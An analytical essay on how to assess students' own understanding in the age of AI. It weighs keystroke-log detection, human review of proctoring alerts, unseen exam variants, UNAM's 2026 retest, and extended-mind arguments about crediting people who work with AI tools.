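People who compose a text stop to plan, insert words into earlier sentences and delete whole phrases, while people who copy one have less to decide and type more steadily. Crossley, Holmes and colleagues (2024), in *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs*, collected essays from 4,992 online workers before ChatGPT's release, then paid workers to retype 500 of the better ones. Software distinguished writing from retyping with 99% accuracy, but the test was easy because the copyists had no reason to hide what they were doing.

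*Detecting LLM-Assisted Academic Dishonesty using Keystroke Dynamics* (Mehta, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test. In it, 34 people answered questions on their own and then typed out ChatGPT's answers word for word. Another 90 answered on their own and then reworded AI answers as they typed. The table gives the error rates for LightGBM, a program that uses averages such as the average time a key is held down, and TypeNet, a neural network that processes the sequence of key presses.

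| | Honest writing flagged | AI-assisted writing missed |
|---|---|---|
| Copied word for word, LightGBM | 12.2% | 4.0% |
| Copied word for word, TypeNet | 28.2% | 22.6% |
| Reworded, LightGBM | 26.3% | 15.9% |
| Reworded, TypeNet | 17.4% | 17.5% |

The paper reverses the names of its two kinds of error in a later experiment, so the columns may be swapped. That wouldn't matter for TypeNet on reworded text, where both error rates are about 17%. If those rates held for whole essays, and students had reworded AI text in 9% of them, about 68% of the essays TypeNet flagged would be honest. That share is far higher than for the AI-text detector in the earlier example with the same 9%, although that detector didn't have to deal with reworded text.

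The programs also performed poorly on unfamiliar data. When Mehta and colleagues trained LightGBM on two older collections of typing and tested it on the new ones, it put nearly everything in one category, misclassifying 95% of one kind of writing and 1% of the other.

Ferlazzo (2026), in *Bucknell Research Uses Typing Patterns to Detect AI-assisted Academic Dishonesty*, reports that the programs had "very high accuracy" under controlled conditions. The best results came from tests that relied wholly or partly on the older data, in which nobody used AI. In one collection, people retyped parts of a Steve Jobs speech. Rajesh Kumar, who helped lead the study, told Ferlazzo that the method isn't ready to decide misconduct cases by itself.

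Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, used typing records from 4,971 writers. The program is based on the idea that people pause longer before difficult words when composing, but hardly do so when copying. Given one genuine record and one copied or faked one, it would rank the genuine one higher about 83% of the time. Condrey works for Writerslogic, which has a commercial interest in the method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

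Even a perfect program of this kind would detect whether someone composed a text while typing it, not whether they understood it. Someone who makes up a confused argument at the keyboard would pass, and someone who types up a brilliant essay they drafted by hand might fail. In one of the older collections that Mehta and colleagues used, the participants had written the "copied" texts themselves.

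### Can a human reviewer catch false alarms?

The usual safeguard is to have a person check each alert before anyone acts on it. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) tested this on the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home on camera. The researchers, who work for Duolingo, added fake copying alerts to 170 sessions in which neither the software nor the staff had found any misconduct. The staff who reviewed the recordings didn't know that any alerts were fake, and they rejected only 50% of the fake ones.

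Duolingo then changed its guidelines so that reviewers could no longer count irregular typing as support for an alert, and had to reject the alert unless they saw something suspicious in the video. In a second set of 170 sessions, they rejected 71%. They also rejected a slightly higher share of real alerts, 13% compared with 9%, but nobody knows how many of those were correct.

| Fake alerts rejected | Old guidelines | New guidelines |
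|---|---|---|
| Western test-takers | 68% | 87% |
| Chinese test-takers | 18% | 71% |
| Indian test-takers | 40% | 58% |

Each figure comes from only 15 to 30 people, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The two sets of sessions were also months apart, so something besides the guidelines may have changed. Still, reviewers who see an alarm evidently often find a reason to believe it, and may do so more readily for some nationalities.

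Belzak and colleagues put the software's false-positive rate at about 1%. Among 10,000 honest test-takers, that would mean about 100 false alarms, and reviewers would uphold 29 of them at the newer rate. The true number could be higher because the software had found nothing odd about the typing in the experiment's sessions, while in a real false alarm the typing probably does look odd.

### Marks for drafts and transcripts

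Some teachers now grade the process. One participant at the computing workshop proposed asking for the finished program, the AI logs with the student's own contribution marked, and a video reflection. But teachers there mostly saw such records as a way to make students reflect, not as reliable evidence for grading. Akbar and colleagues report that students leave out some of their AI use, disagree about what counts as AI, or declare none to avoid writing up the details. When one teacher asked for transcripts of students' own evaluations of AI work, the students used AI to write the transcripts.

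*Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) describes a university course in which students upload their conversations with an AI, and another AI scores them for engagement and for the concepts they cover. Students get their scores by email after each lecture. This saves time, and no teacher has to read private chats. But a student can ask many questions about a concept without understanding the answers.

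In their typed exam, Challen and Zilles credit only what the student brought into the conversation, which would be a sensible way to read any transcript. Ines would get credit for the idea if she asked a chatbot what happens when drivers can park elsewhere, but Tom wouldn't if the chatbot raised the problem and he replied "good point, add that".

There is little evidence on graded drafts and transcripts, and most of it is teachers' experience. No study seems to have compared those grades with scores on a supervised test of the same material. Until one does, a high grade for drafts or transcripts is better evidence that a student followed the instructions than that they understand the subject.

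### The costs of watching people write

Keystroke records reveal more than most students probably realise. Mehta and colleagues cite research in which about 100 key presses were enough to pick one person out of 1,000, and Condrey cites work showing that typing can also reveal stress and anxiety. Some universities have asked for records that have little to do with writing. RNZ (2025) reports that the Australian Catholic University asked students accused of using AI for their internet search histories. One student whom it had wrongly accused said of the university, "They're not police." The university has since dropped the practice.

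Monitoring can also change the writing. Keystroke detection works only if the platform blocks pasting and automatic completion, and Mehta's team also had the 90 participants in the rewording study turn off grammar tools. Those restrictions are a burden for someone who writes by moving paragraphs around. People may try out fewer ideas if they know that a teacher might read every abandoned sentence.

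Among honest people, those who work in unusual ways are the most likely to look guilty. Condrey warns that typing records may mislead about people who write in a second language, have motor impairments, or use dictation or screen readers. Someone who plans an essay on a walk and then types it in one go may also look as if they copied it. A dishonest person can fake a record of honest work, so a clean record doesn't prove innocence.

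### Records as a defence

Despite these problems, a record may be an honest student's best protection, since it gives them evidence to point to that an AI-text detector's score does not. Reagle suspected a few students of misusing AI until their version histories showed otherwise. Leigh Burrell, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown, received a zero because her professor thought AI had done her assignment. She got her grade back after submitting 15 pages of time-stamped screenshots and notes, according to DevX's *Students recording homework sessions to counter AI accusations*.

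Drafts don't always persuade a panel. *AI and academic misconduct*, published by the OIA, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, describes a postgraduate accused of using AI who supplied earlier versions of an essay, but the university upheld the charge. Part of the accusation was that the essay cited sources that didn't exist, which drafts may do little to explain.

Students can limit the intrusion by keeping the record themselves and sharing it only if someone questions their work. LibreTexts' *How can I protect myself against false accusations of using AI* recommends keeping such records, but tells students to check first whether the software's maker will sell their writing or train AI on it. Record-keeping could still become compulsory in practice. Once most students can produce a history, a student who can't may look suspicious, just as employers in Spence's model take a missing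 qualification as a bad sign.

Records seem most useful for deciding what to ask. At the University of Melbourne, integrity officers often ask accused students to provide drafts, notes and editing histories and to explain their work aloud, according to the student magazine Farrago. *Humanly* (2026), a writing platform that logs how a text was written, presents its certificates as support for human judgment rather than a replacement.

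Tom's teacher could point to the moment when 27.5% appeared in his report, already correct, and ask him to work it out again. If he did the sum on paper the first time, he should need only a minute or two. She could ask Ines why she stopped trusting the 3% figure at €4, and whether she would trust it at €2.20.

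## Do unseen variants under supervision separate borrowed from own competence?

If Tom expects his teacher to ask how he got 27.5%, he can learn the sum from his report the night before, but he can't prepare that way for a problem he has never seen. An unseen variant should therefore separate students who understood the original from those who copied it, though the result depends heavily on how the teacher changes the problem and whether the student has a chatbot at hand.

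### One problem, four variants

Suppose a class hands in homework that includes this question. A box holds ten light bulbs, three of them faulty, and you take out two at random. What is the chance that at least one is faulty? The usual method is to work out the chance that both bulbs work and subtract it from 1. Seven of the ten bulbs work, and if the first one does, so do six of the remaining nine:

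1 − (7/10 × 6/9) = 8/15 ≈ 53%

| Variant | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| New numbers | The box holds 12 bulbs, four of them faulty. | 19/33, or about 58% |
| New story | An exam covers two topics picked at random from ten. Priya hasn't revised three of the ten. How likely is the exam to catch her out? | 8/15, as before |
| Changed condition | The ten bulbs come in five sealed packs of two. One pack has two faulty bulbs and another has one. You take one pack at random. | 2/5, or 40% |
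| Planted error | A student says that each bulb has a 3/10 chance of being faulty, so the chance that at least one is faulty is 6/10. What is wrong? | It counts the case where both are faulty twice |

A student who has memorized the steps can pass the first variant by putting in new numbers, so passing shows only that the student can carry out the method. Failing it is hard to explain if the student did the homework unaided, unless the working shows an arithmetic error.

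The second variant requires the student to notice that revision topics can behave like light bulbs. A student who fails may not know the method, or may know it but not see that it applies.

In the third variant, the usual method still gives 53%, but this is wrong because the method assumes that any two bulbs are equally likely to come out together. The arithmetic is easier than in the original, so a student who gets it wrong has probably applied the method without checking what it assumes. Tom made the same mistake about the free car park.

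The fourth tests judgment rather than calculation. The chance that both bulbs are faulty is 1/15, and subtracting it from 9/15 gives the correct 8/15. A tempting wrong answer is that the second bulb's chance of being faulty should be 2/9 instead of 3/10. It would be 2/9 if we knew the first bulb was faulty, but before either is checked, each has a 3/10 chance. A student who gives this answer has noticed that the two draws affect each other but misapplied the idea. They probably understand more than a student who finds nothing wrong, though both would fail if the teacher only marked answers right or wrong.

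How much a pass or a fail should count depends on how often each kind of student passes. The figures below are invented, and the teacher starts out 50% confident that the student understands.

| | Pass rate if they understand | Pass rate if they don't | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | 95% | 40% | 70% | 8% |
| New story, hard to recognise | 40% | 5% | 89% | 39% |

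A close variant is most informative when the student fails it, and a distant variant when the student passes it. A teacher looking for borrowed work should therefore start with small changes. It would also help to try each variant on people known to understand the subject, since otherwise the teacher is guessing how they would perform.

### Knowing a solution and not using it

Psychologists have found that transfer, which means using what was learned in one case to solve a different one, is surprisingly hard, so a 40% pass rate may not be low for people who understand the original problem. In the best-known experiments, published in the early 1980s, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays, when rays strong enough to kill it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions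 so that they meet at the tumour. Only about one person in ten thought of it unaided.

Other participants first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. Mines on the roads would go off under a large force, so the general divided the army into small groups, which took different roads and met at the fortress. Roughly 30% of them then solved the tumour problem. When the experimenters told them the story might help, the figure rose to about 75%. More than half of those who could use the story had not thought to use it, although they had read it only minutes before.

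Failing a distant variant is therefore weak evidence that a student's competence was borrowed. Students who have practised a method for a term should transfer it more often than people who have read one story, but some will still miss the connection. The experiments also suggest giving a hint to see whether it helps. If a student is stuck on Priya's exam, the teacher can ask whether it resembles anything in the homework. That question will often help a student who understood the bulbs, but it is less likely to help students who copied the answer, because they have little to recall.

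They also give a reason to judge Feynman's engineering candidate less harshly. Feynman didn't remind him of the refraction problem he had just solved, so we don't know whether a hint would have helped him with the glass book.

### AI can solve the variant too

Changing the question does little good if students answer it at home. Walker, Kalaydzhieva and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics*, tested ChatGPT on all eight first-year mathematics exams at a leading British university. They collected five answers to each of the 33 questions, copied them out by hand and mixed them in with the students' scripts. As far as the researchers know, the markers were unaware of this when they started marking.

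| | ChatGPT | 128 students |
|---|---|---|
| Average mark over the eight exams | 71.1 | 69.1 |
| Standard deviation of that average | 1.5 | 15.1 |
| Lowest average on any one exam | 53.8 | 63.7 |
| Highest average on any one exam | 86.2 | 75.4 |

An average of 71 would earn a first-class degree. The small spread matters even more to an examiner, because an exam on which everybody gets about the same mark doesn't separate strong students from weak ones. The figure of 1.5 overstates ChatGPT's consistency, since good and bad answers cancel out over eight exams. On single exams, its marks had a standard deviation of 3 to 7, compared with 14 to 25 for the students.

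ChatGPT averaged 82% on comprehension questions, the same as on factual ones and slightly better than its 76% on routine procedures. Teachers who hope to keep AI out by asking for comprehension instead of routine calculation may therefore not succeed. ChatGPT averaged only 67% when it had to apply ideas in new situations, though its marks varied so widely within each question type that these gaps are uncertain. It also did badly when it had to decide whether a statement was true and then prove or disprove it.

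Teachers shouldn't build an exam around those weaknesses. ChatGPT's worst result, in integration, came mostly from using theorems that students meet in their third year, and giving it the lecture notes might have prevented that. Walker and colleagues, who used a system from March 2025, call their results a crude lower bound and conclude that questions written for supervised exams are unfit for unsupervised ones. In October 2026 OpenAI released a correct AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, so a teacher should now assume that AI can solve any variant of a first-year problem.

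### Keeping the questions unseen

Supervision doesn't help much either if students know what will be on the exam. Large courses often can't seat everyone at once, so early candidates can tell later ones what to expect. Binglin Chen, Matthew West and Craig Zilles studied this in 2018, before chatbots, in a course where 425 students took computerised exams over several days. They looked for students who had spent a suspicious amount of time practising the exact problems that appeared on the exam, and classed about 5.5% as having received tips.

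When everyone got the same problem, these students gained about 13 percentage points, even though the computer gave each student different numbers. The advantage fell to 2 or 3 points when the computer drew each student's problem from a pool of two or four. Changing only the numbers did not protect the exam because a student who knows which problem is coming can learn the method for it. Drawing problems from a pool worked better because students had more to pass on and more to learn.

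The researchers used practice records to infer who had been tipped off, so they may have included some lucky guessers. Pools also raise a fairness issue, because no two problems are equally hard. A teacher can reduce it by pooling problems with similar past scores.

### How far should marks fall?

Teachers who move an assessment into an exam room usually see marks drop, and it is tempting to blame the whole drop on AI. But students did worse in exam rooms before chatbots too, because they had less time and no notes. Suppose a class averages 95 on take-home work and 60 in a supervised exam. Before AI, classes on the same course averaged 80 and 68. The excess drop is

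(95 − 60) − (80 − 68) = 35 − 12 = 23 points

This is the difference-in-differences method from the study of Texas grades. If a gap of 12 points is still normal, a class that scores 60 under supervision should get about 72 at home. It got 95, so the take-home marks are about 23 points higher than these students would get unaided.

Whether the students know less than earlier classes is a separate question. The evidence on it is the 8-point fall in supervised marks, from 68 to 60. AI may have caused that fall by replacing practice, or the course may have enrolled weaker students. A weaker class would normally do worse at home too, so changed enrolment could explain the 8 points but not the 23.

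The 23 points are reliable only if 12 is still the normal gap, and several things could have widened it:

- students who have sat few exams may be more anxious in them;
- the new exam may be harder, or allow less time per question;
- the course may now attract more people who struggle under time pressure, such as those working in a second language.

If these together lower the class's exam marks by 5 points but don't affect its take-home marks, the overstatement is 18 points. Other errors go the opposite way. Take-home marks can't exceed 100, which limits how much AI can inflate the best students' marks. People with doubtful marks may also leave before the second test, as many seem to have done at Brown.

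A teacher can remove some of this doubt by writing two papers, A and B. Half the class does A at home and B in the exam room, and the other half does the reverse. Any difference in difficulty between the papers then cancels out. Using the same time limit in both places would remove another difference.

The score drop on a supervised variant doesn't work well for judging one student, because drops vary a lot even among honest students. If honest students drop 12 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12, about 3% of them will drop 35 points or more. That is five or six students in a class of 200, so a large drop justifies talking with the student but not penalizing them.

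### Mexico's national university retests its applicants

The National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) faced this problem on a large scale in 2026, when it first held its undergraduate entrance exam online, with an AI system monitoring the candidates. According to UNAM's *Recomendación de la Comisión Técnica* (2026), 16.3% of applicants answered at least 100 of the 120 questions correctly, compared with 3.5% between 2021 and 2025. The share with 110 or more correct rose from about 0.9% to 5.5%.

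At the old rate, about 1,350 people would have scored 110 or more on the roughly 150,000 tests, but about 8,250 did. The excess was roughly five in six of these top scores, but no one could tell from the totals whose they were. CNN's *A top Mexican university used AI to prevent exam cheating* (2026) reported that UNAM annulled around 3,000 tests and suspected that people had used AI or seen the questions in advance.

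A commission of experts then recommended a second exam, in person with human supervisors. UNAM called back everyone it had offered a place. It also called anyone whose online score would have been high enough for their course in at least one year since 2021, because they might have lost a place to someone who cheated. Different sessions would get different versions of the exam, and only the new score would count, according to *Examen de control presencial* (2026) in Gaceta UNAM, the university's own newspaper. The final list had 58,783 names (Gaceta UNAM, 2026).

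*Examen de control de la UNAM* (Toribio, 2026) compared the online and control exam scores of 36,719 people and found a median fall of 30 correct answers. Of about 6,000 who had scored 110 or more online, only about 90 did so again on the control exam. UNAM eventually admitted 20,923 people, according to *Ingreso a la UNAM, entre alegrías, fallas y cancelaciones* (Aquino, 2026).

The 98.5% of top scorers who lost their place at the top did not necessarily all cheat, since someone who honestly got 112 the first time and 107 the second would be counted among them. Some fall is also normal when a university retests people because they scored well, since a few of them had been lucky with the questions. But luck can't explain much of a fall of 30, because a person who can answer 80% of such questions would typically vary by only four or five correct answers between 120-question papers.

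Other causes of the drop are harder to measure. Earlier applicants sat the exam only once, so there is no baseline for how much scores normally fall on a second exam. The second exam may have been harder, and applicants may have stopped studying or been more nervous. Some applicants also complained of connection problems and disappearing answers, according to ejecentral's *Reportan fallas en el Examen de Control de la UNAM en CDMX* (2026).

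El Imparcial's *UNAM aplicó examen de control y recibió ausentismo como respuesta* (2026) reported that about 22,000 of those called did not turn up. Some probably stayed away because they expected to be caught, in which case the median fall understates the problem. Others may have found a place elsewhere or been unable to travel to one of the four test sites. One applicant CNN interviewed lives 400 km from Mexico City.

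The retest also can't show how much of the inflation was due to AI. The commission's technical report found security failures and overexposed questions (Toribio, 2026, *UNAM mantuvo examen pese a hallar trampas; irregularidades en prueba online*). If questions had circulated beforehand, applicants could have memorized answers without a chatbot. UNAM had also set no measures of whether its AI monitoring worked (Toribio, 2026, *UNAM puso su examen de ingreso bajo vigilancia de la IA*), so the lack of an alert was weak evidence that an applicant hadn't cheated.

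Still, the retest was probably the right decision, because it let UNAM allocate places fairly without proving who had cheated or how. Honest applicants had to qualify twice, however, and the rector apologised to them. One of them, Didier, won a place to study biology in both exams but told Aquino that the process had worn him down. UNAM has since decided to keep the exam in person for now, calling this the safest method, according to Gaceta UNAM's *Informe final y primeras medidas* (2026).

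### Glasses, earpieces and other hidden help

Exam supervisors can keep out only the tools they can find. UNAM detected 22 attempts to cheat at the retest in Mexico City, according to a W Radio headline linked in García Ortiz (2026), *Examen de ingreso UNAM*, but nobody can count the attempts that succeeded. Glasses with a built-in camera and a speaker or small display can now connect the wearer to an AI system, and some look much like ordinary glasses. A supervisor watching for phones under desks could easily miss them.

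Exam boards can ask candidates to leave connected devices outside, inspect glasses at the door and provide computers without internet access. But they can't simply ban glasses or hearing aids, because many people need them, even though some connect to a phone. Candidates who rely on them should be able to have them checked privately before exam day. Checks will also get harder as devices shrink.

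A few hidden devices weaken an exam only slightly as evidence of understanding. Suppose 95% of people who understand the material pass a supervised variant, and 10% of those who don't understand it also pass. A pass then raises a teacher's confidence that a student understands from 50% to 90%. If 5% of those who don't understand wear a device that guarantees a pass, the teacher's confidence rises to 87% instead. If half of them wear one, it rises only to 63%. Even a few devices can make a competitive exam very unfair, though, because each successful cheat may take an honest applicant's place.

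A five-minute conversation about one answer from the script is a useful second check on a surprising result.

### Work that doesn't fit in an exam

A two-hour exam suits a problem about light bulbs better than a dissertation or a large program. For longer work, teachers can ask students to change what they wrote in the exam room. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (Mahmoud, 2026), a review of research on teaching with AI, recommends asking students to change their code some time after they hand it in, as well as asking them to find faults and explain their design. The delay is meant to test whether students still understand any of the code after their conversation with the chatbot is over.

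Suppose a student's program calculates a month's average rainfall. Two weeks later, the teacher explains that the gauge records −1 on days when it is broken, and the student has to make the program ignore those days. A student who doesn't understand the code may leave them out of the total but still divide by the full number of days, which makes the average too low.

Honest programmers forget their own code too, so the student should have time to reread it first. A student who didn't write the program could also use the two weeks to study it, but might well understand it by then. Mahmoud offers delayed requests as a principle for designing courses, not a proven test. Researchers could test how well these requests work by randomly varying the delay and comparing the results with a supervised exam on the same skills. They would also need to include students who wrote their programs without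 AI, because a delay long enough to expose every borrower may also make many real authors fail.

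## Does unaided understanding matter when the tool is always at hand?

A student who is unable in an exam to make the rainfall program skip days with invalid data could probably fix it at home in a minute with a chatbot. If he will have a chatbot in every job, it isn't obvious why it matters that he can't fix the program without one.

### The case for judging people with their tools

Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, said in November 2026 that pushing a return to in-person assessment would be the "worst thing" universities could do about AI (Times Higher Education, *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’*, 2026). Coate considers such exams a poor test of students' skills. An exam without AI measures how people perform in conditions they may rarely meet again, and doesn't measure how well they use AI. The House of Lords Library's *Is AI weakening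 the value of a university degree?* (2026) notes that AI is also changing the skills that graduate jobs require. Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026) report in *Making AI work for students* that most students who took part in a recent English research project felt strongly that they would need to be AI literate after university.

Some employers already have job candidates use AI in interviews. In June 2025 the design-software company Canva announced that it expected candidates for many engineering jobs to use AI in technical interviews, and Meta began trying out coding interviews with an AI assistant the same year. AI could solve Canva's old questions almost at once, so the company switched to larger and vaguer ones, such as building a control system for aircraft taking off and landing at a busy airport. Canva said that candidates with little experience of AI often struggled because they couldn't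 guide it or see when its suggestions were poor. Canva's experience supports testing people with AI, but not judging them by finished work alone, because its interviewers also watch candidates and ask them questions.

Professionals also depend on many things they don't understand. *Artificial intelligence should genuinely support clinical reasoning and decision making* gives the example of doctors, who can safely use laboratory tests and MRI scans without understanding the chemistry or physics in depth. They can because manufacturers and government bodies have taken responsibility for making the devices work. Tom has no such guarantee for a chatbot's advice on parking prices, so perhaps nobody will check it if he doesn't.

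### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998) make the more radical argument, in *The Extended Mind*, that a tool can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and walks there. Inga remembers the address and walks there too. They argue that both Otto and Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before they checked, because the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. On their view, if Otto had written 51st Street by mistake, he would have held a different belief, although his brain would have been the same.

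Four features make Otto's case a clear one:

1. he rarely acts without the notebook when it would be relevant;
2. he can get at the information easily;
3. he accepts it automatically;
4. he consciously accepted it at some point in the past, which is why it is in the notebook.

Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and the fourth debatable. They also answer the objection that Otto could lose his notebook or be unable to read it in the shower. Inga can't consult her memory when she is asleep or very drunk, yet nobody says she loses her beliefs at those times. By this reasoning, testing Tom without his chatbot is a little like testing Inga while she is drunk.

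A chatbot that Tom uses all day meets the first two conditions well. The third is more awkward, because the more automatically Tom accepts its answers, the better it qualifies as part of his mind and the less likely he is to notice when it is wrong. The chatbot mostly fails the fourth, because it produces reasoning that Tom has never considered, whereas Otto's notebook gives back what he put in. For this reason, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose a category called "midtended" cognition, which falls between creation that a person directs from within and thinking that extends into outside objects.

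Andy Clark applied the argument to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). Clark holds that humans have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, and points out that people have worried about new mental tools since Plato, who feared that writing would make readers forgetful. Clark also says that people will need to learn when to trust AI. One of Clark's examples is the board game Go, where human players began to make more original moves after a program beat the best of them. Tournament players compete without the program, though, so the example shows a tool improving people's unaided skill, which both sides would welcome.

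Otto's story is also about a belief, and understanding requires more than belief. If Otto reads "income would rise by 27.5%" in his notebook, he can't learn from that entry what happens when a free car park opens. Tom can ask his chatbot, though, so the two together might pass every test of understanding on Hills's list.

### Who gets the credit?

Seneca tells of a rich Roman, Calvisius Sabinus, who had a terrible memory but wanted to seem learned. He bought slaves who knew Homer, Hesiod and the lyric poets by heart, had them feed him lines at dinner, and thought he knew whatever anyone in his household knew. One guest suggested that he take up wrestling. When Sabinus protested that he was barely alive, the guest reminded him how many healthy slaves he had.

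Most people would side with the guest, but it is harder to say what Sabinus lacked. Many philosophers hold that to know something, a person must get it right through their own abilities, and so deserve some credit for it. Wheeler notes in *Knowledge, Credit, and the Extended Mind, or what Calvisius Sabinus got Right* that these philosophers usually place those abilities inside the head, a view that Clark and Chalmers reject.

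In The Brains Blog's *Symposium on Pritchard’s Socially Extended Scientific Knowledge*, Duncan Pritchard accepts that tools can extend what a person knows, so long as the person's own "cognitive agency" still plays a significant part in explaining the success. The tool must also become integrated into the person's way of thinking, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Extended Epistemology*. Otto built his notebook, keeps it up to date and knows when to open it, so he has a good claim to credit. If Tom pasted in the assignment and handed in the result, his claim is much weaker.

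*How Far Can Extended Knowledge Be Extended?* describes a second condition in Pritchard's theory, that people must take responsibility for their beliefs, and argues that the theory has trouble when the outside help is another knowledgeable person. A chatbot is a difficult case because it is an object, like a notebook, but gives reasons, like a colleague.

In *Extended Virtue Epistemology*, Pritchard argues that knowledge can extend into tools more easily than intellectual virtues such as humility, conscientiousness and tenacity can. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), which summarises a later book of Pritchard's, these virtues take motivation, effort and reflection, so people can't hand them over to a machine. The virtues also lead people to want to understand a thing instead of just knowing it. Tom can leave the multiplication to a machine, but he has to care whether the 3%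 figure still applies.

A rough way to judge how much credit Tom deserves is to ask whether his classmates would have done equally well with the same chatbot. If they all would have, Tom's abilities explain little about the quality of his report, but ability explains a lot if the good reports come mostly from students who thought to ask where else drivers could park. The test isn't perfect, since everyone in a room can read the same clock and each still deserves credit for reading it.

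An employer may not care who deserves credit for the work. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* contrasts the extended mind with distributed cognition, a research tradition that studies how people and tools divide work. A company that needs a parking policy can reasonably ask how well Tom, his colleagues and their software perform together. A university is in a different position because it awards the degree to Tom alone.

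### What Tom can't do with a chatbot alone

The first practical reason to value unaided understanding is that it helps people catch the tool's mistakes. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI shifts the work of evaluating an answer to the user and also makes that work easier to skip. To catch a wrong answer, the user has to check it and know enough to see the error. Many people don't check. *Redefining intelligence* cites research in policing and criminal justice in which the human supervisors of AI systems often failed to scrutinise them and rarely used their own judgment. Ines's understanding therefore doesn't guarantee that she will catch an error, but she has a better chance than Tom if they both check.

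Tools also fail. Clark worries that people who rely on generative AI are making themselves vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks, according to New Scientist. Comparing such failures with Inga's sleep somewhat understates the risk, because people sleep and get drunk at different times, while an outage affects everyone who uses the service. A hospital can cover for one exhausted doctor, but it would struggle if all its doctors lost the same abilities at once.

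Tom is also responsible for what he recommends. If the council adopts his price and income falls, the councillors will want to know why he recommended it. He could put their questions to the chatbot during the meeting, but he would still have to decide whether to vouch for its answers, and that is hard to do honestly if he can't tell good ones from bad.

The last argument is that unaided understanding helps with later learning. Later courses build on earlier ones, and the pupils in China who skipped their homework did worse in exams. People who lack the basics may also not know what to ask. Tom, for example, might never have asked about a free car park. But a good chatbot could raise the problem unprompted, and this argument will get weaker if chatbots do so reliably.

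### Do people who know more get better results with the same AI?

Much of this dispute depends on the factual question of whether people who understand a subject do better work with AI than people who don't. If they do, even an employer who cares only about results should test for understanding. If both groups do equally well, that employer can stop testing, and the remaining reasons to test are outages, responsibility and learning.

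In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents, some of whom got an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems those agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most experienced and skilled gained only a little speed and the quality of their work fell slightly. The assistant was trained on conversations of the company's best agents, so its suggestions gave beginners much of what the experts already knew. When the assistant went down, agents who had used it still did better than they had before they got it, which suggests they had learned from it.

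*The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli et al., 2025) describes an experiment at IG, a British online trading company, that compared the web analysts who normally write the company's articles with marketing specialists and technology specialists. With AI, all three groups planned articles about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote them about as well as the analysts, but the technology specialists wrote less well. Perhaps the marketing specialists knew enough about this kind of writing to recognise a good draft and fix a bad one.

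AI can also widen the gap between strong and weak performers. In an experiment first reported in 2024, Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser. It had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses had been doing well improved by about 15%, while struggling owners did about 8% worse than similar owners without it. Both groups could get equally good advice from the AI, so the difference probably came from what they asked or which suggestions they followed.

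Beginners can fail to get an answer that the AI is able to give. In a trial published in 2026, Bean and colleagues gave about 1,300 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. The AI systems identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description. People using the same systems identified one in fewer than 35% of cases, and did no better than a group that used whatever they normally would at home. Many of them left out details that the AI needed. The trial had no group of doctors using the same systems, so it doesn't show how much medical knowledge would have helped.

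These studies have mixed results, and none of them tested people's unaided understanding and then checked whether it predicted their results with AI. They used experience, occupation or past success instead. A shopkeeper whose business is doing well may have more money as well as better judgment. No single study here is enough to support a general conclusion, but together they suggest that knowledge matters least when AI can supply a complete answer to a clear question, and more when people have to work out what to ask, supply the facts or choose between suggestions.

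### When checking stops helping

The AI in most of these experiments is now old. The support agents used a system based on GPT-3, and the British adults used systems from 2024. Better AI could make understanding less useful. Suppose Ines corrects 70% of an AI's wrong answers but also changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones, while Tom accepts every answer.

| AI answers that are wrong | Wrong answers in Tom's work | Wrong answers in Ines's work |
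|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 7.6% |
| 10% | 10% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.3% |

Ines does much better than Tom when the AI is often wrong. Once its error rate falls below about 2.8%, she does worse than he does, because she introduces more errors than she fixes. She could avoid this by overriding the AI only when she is very sure, but she would have to know how accurate it had become.

Something similar may already have happened to doctors. In a 2024 experiment by Goh and colleagues, doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for doctors who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors understood medicine well, but that didn't help them get the most from the tool. People using ChatGPT in the logic-test experiments also scored slightly lower than ChatGPT alone.

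Chess went through the same change earlier. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, the teams that won freestyle tournaments, where players could use computers, had the best methods of working with their machines, but neither the strongest players nor the strongest computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. But the rules of chess define winning, while Tom's town has to decide whether it wants more income, fewer cars or happier shopkeepers. Even with a better AI, somebody still needs to understand that choice.

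### Two kinds of assessment

Universities can avoid choosing between the two sides by testing both students' unaided understanding and their work with AI. Since 2025, the University of Sydney has divided its assessments into "secure" and "open". Secure assessments are supervised, and the teacher decides whether students may use AI. Students may use it in open assessments, such as essays written at home. Fleming and Harrison-Graves describe a similar "two lane model" at the University of Bath, where an assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or assume that students will use AI. The University of Glasgow's *GenAI for Assessment Guidance in Academic Year 2026-27* (2026) also sets out a supervised and an unsupervised scenario.

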